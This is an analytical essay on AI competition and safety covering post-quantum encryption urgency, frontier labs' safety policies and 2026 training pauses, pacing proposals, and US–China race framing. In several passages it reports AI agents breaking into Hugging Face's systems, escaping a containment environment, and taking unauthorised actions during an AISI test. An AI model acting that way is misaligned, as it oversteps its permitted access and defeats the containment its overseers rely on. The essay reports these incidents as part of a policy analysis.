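A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca explains the hurry. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, switching to new encryption takes *y* years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption *z* years from now. Some secrets will leak if *x* + *y* > *z*. If files must stay secret for ten years and the switch takes four, the old encryption has to hold for 14 years. A six-month switch reduces that to ten and a half. AI has probably shortened *z*, but the companies have not made public by how much.

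The rule matters because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and a patch can't protect traffic that has already been recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already doing this. They began because they expected quantum computers, but AI gives them another reason to collect as much as they can before everyone switches to new encryption. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that AI adds to the pressure to break in early, though attackers can record much of the traffic from cables without breaking into anything.

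On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The same day, however, the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. Both statements can be sound, since a military plan may have to stay secret for decades, unlike a bank password that can be changed next week.

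Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery. He kept the existing 2030 deadline for the most important systems, but warned organisations against treating it as optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

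### What the disclosure suggests about competition

Anthropic and OpenAI, who are direct rivals, issued a joint statement that Ma (2026) called rare in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. Competitive pressure might have led either company to publish first and take the credit. Three days earlier, both had joined Google, Microsoft, Apple and three other firms in backing the US government's call for new encryption, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

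So rivals can cooperate on a serious danger, at least when they give up little by doing so. Neither company gave up a product by withholding its methods, and both would have lost a great deal if attackers had broken the encryption their customers use. Cooperation would be harder if restraint delayed a profitable model. The joint statement also contains an argument typical of a race, that American laboratories are not the only ones and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

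Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is useful for the single-actor test. They have not said whether they found the same ones. If they did, neither could have prevented the discovery by not looking. But if one company had published its method, the other's silence would have protected nobody, so a single developer may be able to turn a dangerous discovery, even one it could not have prevented, into a disaster.

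Telling the US government first was a sensible way to protect the public, but it also gave the NSA, a codebreaking agency, early knowledge of weaknesses in encryption that other countries still use. China cannot check that the NSA is only repairing American systems, so it may assume the agency is also exploiting the weaknesses and step up its own efforts. That would be another case of the cybersecurity dilemma, even though nobody had broken into a network.

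### Do governments break in earlier or escalate faster?

Governments were breaking into each other's networks pre-emptively well before AI was much help. In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a policy of "defend forward", which meant disrupting attacks at their source, including inside foreign networks. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon had hidden in US infrastructure, in some cases for at least five years, apparently to be able to disrupt it in a conflict. Japan announced a plan for "active cyber defence" in 2022, and in 2025 passed a law that lets its police and military disable attackers' servers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that governments face pressure to break in pre-emptively, but AI did not create that pressure.

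Evidence that AI has added to it would include an order or doctrine that gives AI as a reason to break in sooner, or a jump in hidden footholds after the models improved sharply in the spring of 2026. The Artex breaches are poor evidence of either. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said such speed comes at the expense of stealth and depth. A government preparing for a future crisis needs an intrusion that stays hidden for years, so a fast, noisy tool is poorly suited to that purpose.

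Two crises from 2019 give mixed evidence on whether cyberattacks escalate conflicts. In June, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes and the United States carried out a cyberattack instead, which suggests that hacking can replace violence. A month earlier, Israel had bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. AI was not a known factor in either decision. To support the prediction, an episode would have to show leaders retaliating sooner or more forcefully because AI had sped up an intrusion or made it harder to interpret.

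Far less is public about these decisions than about the technology. AISI can publish a test result, and a company whose data have been stolen often has to disclose the theft. But governments classify their reasons for ordering an intrusion, and a foothold works best when the victim has not found it. If some government began breaking in earlier this year because of AI, outsiders might learn of the intrusion only years later, as they did with Volt Typhoon, and might never learn the reason.

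## Company records on competition and safety testing

AI companies explain their decisions more openly than intelligence agencies do. Since 2018 the leading developers have made written promises about safety, revised them and sometimes given reasons. These documents can be used to check the idea behind the Uber example, that competition leads people to take less care than they would otherwise choose.

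Nobody can observe how carefully OpenAI would test its models if it had no rivals. The closest evidence is a company's own statement that it would do more if others did the same. Such statements deserve some suspicion, because a company that drops a precaution looks better if it can blame its competitors.

### Promises to stop, and ways out of them

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping a careful project with similar values if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The term means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The company was worried about development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

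Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more specific. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, made a similar promise about models whose risks they could not keep below limits they chose themselves.

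In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception to its safety policy. If another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. OpenAI added a similar exception six months later, writing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

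The reasoning is that a would-be bomb-maker refused by one company's model can use a rival's unprotected model instead, so the first company's strict safeguards prevent less harm than before. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards only if it confirms that the rival has released such a model, judges that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announces it. The company must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

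Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. One weakness is that the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum standard to that of the least careful developer. If every company adopted the same rule, none would fall below that standard, but all could end up only slightly above it.

### Shorter tests and late reports

Reports of weakened safety practice began in 2024. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned that May and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the main safety tests of its GPT-4o model into one week to meet a launch date. The company denied cutting corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

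In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week with a new model. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure to keep a competitive edge. The Decoder noted these reports a few days later, when OpenAI published its new framework.

OpenAI attributed the shorter times to automation. In the framework, it wrote that it needed tests suited to "a faster cadence of model deployment", and it promised occasional deeper checks by experts. Automated tests can cover in hours what used to take people weeks, so the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of care. But automated tests work best on dangers people have already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester described dangers that took people time to find.

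Other companies published their safety findings late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report on it about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing a safety framework, then released Grok 4 in July without a report.

| Date | Decision | What the company said | Did it name competition? |
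|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI promises to help a careful rival that is close to success | It feared a race without time for precautions | Yes, as a danger to avoid |
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause if safeguards fall behind | Stronger models need stricter safeguards | Only as a "race to the top" |
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows itself to lower safeguards | Its own addition to the risk would be small | Yes |
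| March–April 2025 | Google publishes a report weeks after a release | The release was experimental | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI shortens testing | Automated tests are more efficient | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to lower safeguards | A rival could raise the risk for everyone | Yes |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a report | It gave no detailed reason | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | "a collective action problem" | Yes |
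| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training | "at a real competitive cost" | Yes, as a price paid |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays its next model | Six weeks is "very substantial" in a race | Yes, as a price paid |

Companies have cited competition when writing rules for the future or seeking credit for slowing down, but not to explain short tests or late reports, where outsiders most suspect it. The evidence in those cases comes mainly from former employees and unnamed sources. It is plausible, but it doesn't show whether companies were responding to pressure from rivals or just wanted to ship products and make money.

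### What Anthropic said it would do if others did too

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

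Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the fullest statement of the structural argument by any developer. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen", so by its own account it gave up the promise because of a race it expected to face.

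The policy also comes close to showing what a company would choose without competitive pressure, because it lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks every developer of AI that could automate the work of large research teams should make a strong case that even leading states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development and regular risk reports, but wrote that it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide standard unilaterally.

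Competition explains only part of that gap. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the highest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve. For the last reason, it cited RAND's judgment that the strictest level of security for AI models was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from national security agencies. A monopolist would have the same security problem, although it could wait until somebody solved it.

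Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that press accounts blaming competitive pressure oversimplified the decision but did not seem wrong. He also described an effect on other developers: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

### The case that competition improves safety

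Safety testing has grown a great deal since 2019, when no developer had a framework for it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and by late 2025 a dozen companies had done so. Anthropic says its policy led it to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It began using them in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, and some other companies have added similar filters.

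Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. The Grok 4 case fits his account, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over the missing report, and xAI published one in August 2025.

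Amodei also concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads, although leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into both a race towards better safety practices and a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

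Liability gives companies another reason to be careful, because a company that fails to take reasonable care may have to pay for the harm. It works less well for the largest dangers, because a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, and so has only a tenth of the incentive it should have. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it is insufficient without regulation.

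Testing can also fall behind as models become more capable, even when companies do more of it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The pace of development, which competition helps to set, had made a careful test less useful.

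### The pauses of 2026

Two companies slowed down on their own in summer 2026, so competition had not left companies without a choice. One of them, OpenAI, stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety.

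Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during an AISI test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. She observes that the two companies now seem to be competing to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to lose customers to a more capable model.

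More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had meanwhile signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours.

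Amodei went further on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
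- Companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, without waiting for rivals. The other two depend on other people.

Rivals responded quickly, at least in words. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already raised a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. Siddiqui thought agreement might be hard to reach. Within two days of the essay, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call. White found policymakers more divided in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of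 frontier development*.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September as well, after an agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

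Anthropic's choice to wait in November is more informative than what happened in the summer, because any company might stop after a frightening incident to find out what went wrong, whatever its rivals were doing. Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that waiting was a substantial competitive risk. If Anthropic's lead was three months, it risked about half of it.

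It is still a poor experiment. OpenAI had recently slowed down too, so waiting put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than it would have a year earlier. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a company takes more care when it is under less pressure from rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages anyway. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who may be able to check this.

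The episode counts against the strong claim that no company can slow down alone. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic had voluntarily held back training twice, and the first pause did not prevent its stock market debut in November. A delay of a few weeks therefore seems to have been manageable for these companies, but it is unclear whether a year would be.

### How six weeks became two or three days

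The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay had gained a median of two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress in which better AI speeds up the research that produces its successor. The group compares how soon the model reaches a given capability level with and without a policy. Because the inputs are very uncertain, the group reports the median of a wide range of results.

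The estimate implies that the developer makes up about 94% of the six weeks (42 days) lost. It can do this because the delay holds up only one training run. Staff can keep improving their methods and running smaller experiments in the meantime, then use what they have learned in the large run when it starts.

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every developer. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits separately with the same group's model. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

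| Measure | Milestone | Modelled median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait, Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
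| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait, Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

Delaying every model briefly gains more time than delaying one model for long, because the delays add up. But Gould and Bostock found the gain modest, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the delayed one. Amodei had hoped in September for "an extra year or two".

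On its face, the estimate of two to three days strongly supports the structural view. A leading developer made what its chief executive called a substantial sacrifice, and the date of the danger hardly changed. On that reading, the example passes the single-actor test.

However, Anthropic's delay gains little mainly because it is a mild measure. Lifland stresses that the company delayed a training run "while not stopping R&D". The result might be similar if every developer had delayed one run by six weeks. To test the structural claim properly, the group would have to model one company stopping all its research while its rivals carried on, and compare that with every company stopping.

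The estimate also counts only time. Anthropic said it would use the six weeks to improve security and alignment. Better security could lower the risk by preventing the theft of a dangerous model, even if the model arrives no later.

The figure for one delayed run also excludes the effect of Anthropic's example on other companies and legislators, which could easily be larger than the direct effect. If the delay made a mandatory 60-day wait just five percentage points more likely, and that wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about 60 days, the example alone would add an average delay of three days (0.05 × 60), equal to the direct effect.

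There is a precedent for one company's safety practice spreading. Anthropic's 2023 policy bound only Anthropic, but California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish similar frameworks. OpenAI has since issued a separate document explaining how it meets the Californian and European rules. Nobody can say how much of this would have happened without Anthropic, and the rules mostly concern disclosure, which is a much smaller burden on a company than delay. A company's example can also weaken safety commitments elsewhere, as Mowshowitz's remark about the abandoned promise suggests.

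### Attempts to bind every company at once

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people. They argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

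They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought such a limit would help but preferred other methods. A developer could manipulate the score, for example by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. The score would also miss improvements made after pretraining.

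Amodei wants government involved partly because companies that agree among themselves to hold back a product may break competition law. President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after the first pacing essay. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Anthropic had already adopted embedded evaluators on its own, and Amodei says the accord encourages similar steps across the industry.

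Evaluators inside every company could give companies a way to verify each other's precautions, which the teams in the race model lacked. But companies that are only encouraged to admit evaluators can refuse, and evaluators alone do not limit how fast anyone may train a more capable model.

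## Policy documents and media counts on the US–China AI race

A common reply to calls for American AI companies to slow down is that China would not. In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh identified three dangers in this kind of rivalry: talk of a race, an actual race, and a winner with unchecked power. The third has not happened, since American developers lead Chinese ones by months and no government has used that lead to control the others. The evidence on the first two comes from news archives, policy documents and accounts of lobbying.

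### How often the press described a race

CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. It looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more governments or companies. The number of articles with this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015 because other coverage of AI grew faster. Most writers used the frame to explain events. The Americans who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Pentagon.

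*Contending Frames*, a 2021 follow-up by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, covered 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and the researchers recorded 1,702 uses of the competition frame. More than 700 of those uses came in 2020, but they made up only 1.3% of that year's AI articles. The share had again peaked in 2015, then fallen and levelled out. Even so, the frame was about as common in 2020 as the other three in the study combined: killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush.

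These figures only roughly measure talk of a contest with China. The search counted an article if "AI" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race", so it also counted articles about companies competing for customers. It would have missed articles that described a contest with China in other terms. The largest source was PR Newswire, which distributes press releases.

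*The Many Morals of AI* (2026), the newest large count, used software to infer the lesson of each of 12,924 news stories published since 2022 in North America, the Middle East, China and India. North American stories emphasised caution more than innovation or collaboration, which is some evidence against the idea that the American press mostly promotes AI. Because the study measured lessons rather than race framing, it doesn't show whether that framing became more common after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

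American policy hardened after 2020. For several years before that, the share of coverage that framed AI as a race had been flat. If race framing changed the policy, it probably did so more through a small number of officials, advisers and lobbyists than through the volume of news.

### How each side's plans fed the other's

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese academic articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Chinese interest was low until 2015 but rose that year, after the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, a plan to keep its military advantage through new technology. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the White House published two reports on AI. In July 2017 China's State Council issued a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some analysts thought the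 plan closely resembled the White House reports.

The Chinese writers mostly wanted to catch up with the United States, not overtake it. One warned that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, "because war may not give you time". Most of the writers worked for military institutes, universities and companies, many of which stood to gain from more spending. Their articles do not represent official policy, but they show that American plans caused alarm in China before the Chinese plan did in the United States.

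Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what happened next. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that Chinese progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

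Reporters at WIRED traced the key work on these controls to a few people. One was Ben Buchanan, the author of *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

President Trump kept the race framing but changed the policy. His July 2025 plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and, as quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". The administration wanted the world to use American hardware and software, and planned to remove regulations and discourage state laws on AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. Anthropic's Dario Amodei used the same framing to argue for tighter chip controls. Because the framing can support both selling chips to China and withholding them, it cannot by itself explain the policy Washington chose.

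BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States again tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

By then China had proposed its own export controls, in a draft published on 16 October 2026 that covers 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's report that month, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but not using them through a website or an app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. So the draft resembles the American controls in form but leaves out much of what China sends abroad.

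According to an article in China-US Focus, China needs technology that it controls itself because its national security "would face grave threats" if other countries cut it off from advanced models and computing. This is one reason American restrictions might make China compete harder, and it supports the view that policies based on the assumption of a race bring that race about. But China had set targets for making its own chips as early as 2015, so the American restrictions strengthened an existing aim.

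### Is China trying to win?

People who think the race is real can point to official goals, money and products. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of one trillion yuan for AI investment and a report that Beijing had told leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, which is not how governments usually treat an ordinary industry.

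Chinese writers also describe a race. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) describes an escalating contest between models and a narrowing gap with the United States. His evidence includes Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth of 189 models, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek and Zhipu AI followed with strong models.

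Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 warning, thinks the usual American account is wrong about what China wants. In that account, the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whoever builds it first gains a lasting advantage. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke argued that most of China's influential policy advisers were not convinced AGI was close. They also argued that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and mainly wanted AI to raise productivity across the economy. They found no sign of a Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project. They thought the race to AGI was between American companies, which used the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

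Policy documents from the following months mostly support him. China's "AI+" initiative, its fullest national strategy for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which sounds much less like the end point of a race. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would probably need.

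The model releases are harder to interpret. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published their models' weights, so American rivals can download and study them. A government that expected one model to bring lasting dominance would be unlikely to allow that. But free weights also help win customers, and Zhou notes that they threaten American companies that charge for access to closed models. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have also said they want to build AGI. These companies spend much less than American ones, but enough to have stayed within months of the frontier.

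Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the word "race" for several different contests. In his 2019 slides *AGI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh listed competitions for talent, markets and military applications, and noted that they differ. In 2026 the United States and China are clearly competing over models, chips and weapons, but the evidence that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI is weak.

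The blog of AI Impacts, a research group, also distinguishes between situations whose incentives make them a race and situations that people merely treat as one. If the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest, a country that held back could lose a great deal. Otherwise, the US and Chinese governments could be taking large risks for dominance that neither would gain. Chinese policy documents can't show which is true, because that depends on how AI develops and how much advantage a lead brings.

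### Who promoted the race in Washington

Companies began using China as an argument early. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. The New Yorker, which Transformer cites, reported that one official later concluded it was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 a photographer captured the notes Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had with him when he testified to the Senate. They included a reply to any proposal to break up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

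The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, describes how using the US–China race to oppose regulation became an organised effort. In 2021 an industry lobby group published a paper arguing that new competition bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce cited the race in opposing a federal privacy bill. Meanwhile, China was fining Alibaba and Tencent and passing data protection laws, so the claim that Chinese companies faced no such rules was wrong.

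In 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest models. A year later, California passed a narrower safety law. The argument about China was common in these debates, but it is difficult to show that it decided their outcomes.

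Politicians from both parties adopted the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, saying "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, saying "we want to win against China". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

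Transformer's article relies on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported CSET and RAND, two of the organisations that, in Transformer's view, shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses this. But most of the lobbying it describes took place in public, so readers can check it.

Race framing passes the single-actor test for any one company. If Altman had said nothing in 2017, officials would still have heard about China from Schmidt, Zuckerberg, Palantir and the data company Scale AI, and from military staff who had read the Chinese plan themselves. That does not excuse a company that exaggerated the threat to win contracts or avoid rules. Some of these people sincerely feared Chinese power, but outsiders can rarely tell which ones.

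Governments had more choice. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook defended large American technology companies by pointing out that China would not break up its own. The Biden administration rejected this kind of argument in a July 2021 executive order, saying that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The following year it restricted chip exports, and the next administration partly reversed course while talking about the same race. Because the race has only two main contestants, either government could change it a great deal, so the example fails the test for governments.

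### Whether rivalry would have come anyway

Many people who worry about China would reply that the lobbyists were describing a contest that already existed, and the history suggests they are partly right. Chinese military writers were calling for urgent work on AI by 2017, before most of the lobbying that Transformer describes. The two countries were also in conflict over trade and Taiwan, and neither military would have ignored a technology this useful. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves call competition in AI "inevitable for now".

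General rivalry between the US and China does not explain why so many Americans came to think that one side would win for good. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. According to Transformer, the idea of a race with a permanent winner came largely from American researchers, investors and officials who expected AGI soon. Other advisers might well have treated China as a serious competitor without assuming that the first to build AGI would win everything.

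Race framing can fulfil itself by narrowing what governments think they can do, according to essays in a University of Cambridge collection that Computer Weekly summarised in 2026. Samm Sacks gave an example from a conference in Shanghai, which she was attending when Washington released the 2025 plan. A Chinese participant told her group that the plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is only one person's remark, and those people did not lose every argument. At the same conference a year later, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a compilation by an American research institute.

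### An alert channel between the two governments

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks did not cover chip controls. Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and their governments announced the alert channel on 26 September. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI in November and to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

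The two governments' agreement to warn each other is hard to explain on a strict account of the race. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a side with total enmity has no reason to help its rival avoid a disaster. With enmity of 0.8, the rival's success is still worth 0.2 more than a disaster. A warning that makes a disaster ten percentage points less likely if the rival wins is then worth 0.02, provided it doesn't also help the rival win. The agreement suggests that both governments fear some accidents more than each other's progress.

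The agreement is small, however. An alert comes after an incident has begun and does not slow the development of any model. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details. Rivals can also cooperate on emergencies while continuing a dangerous race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building nuclear weapons for decades.

Trump also gave the clearest evidence that race framing still affects precautions. When he agreed to the channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His reluctance had limits, since he signed the voluntary accord with American companies days later. Still, a president citing his country's lead as a reason to hold back on safety rules is close to what Cave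 and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

By 10 November, Bessent expected the new talks to include ways of testing advanced models before release. The meeting in Shenzhen nine days later produced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions and, according to BigGo Finance, an agreement to set "minimum guardrails" for AI. It is unclear what those guardrails would require.

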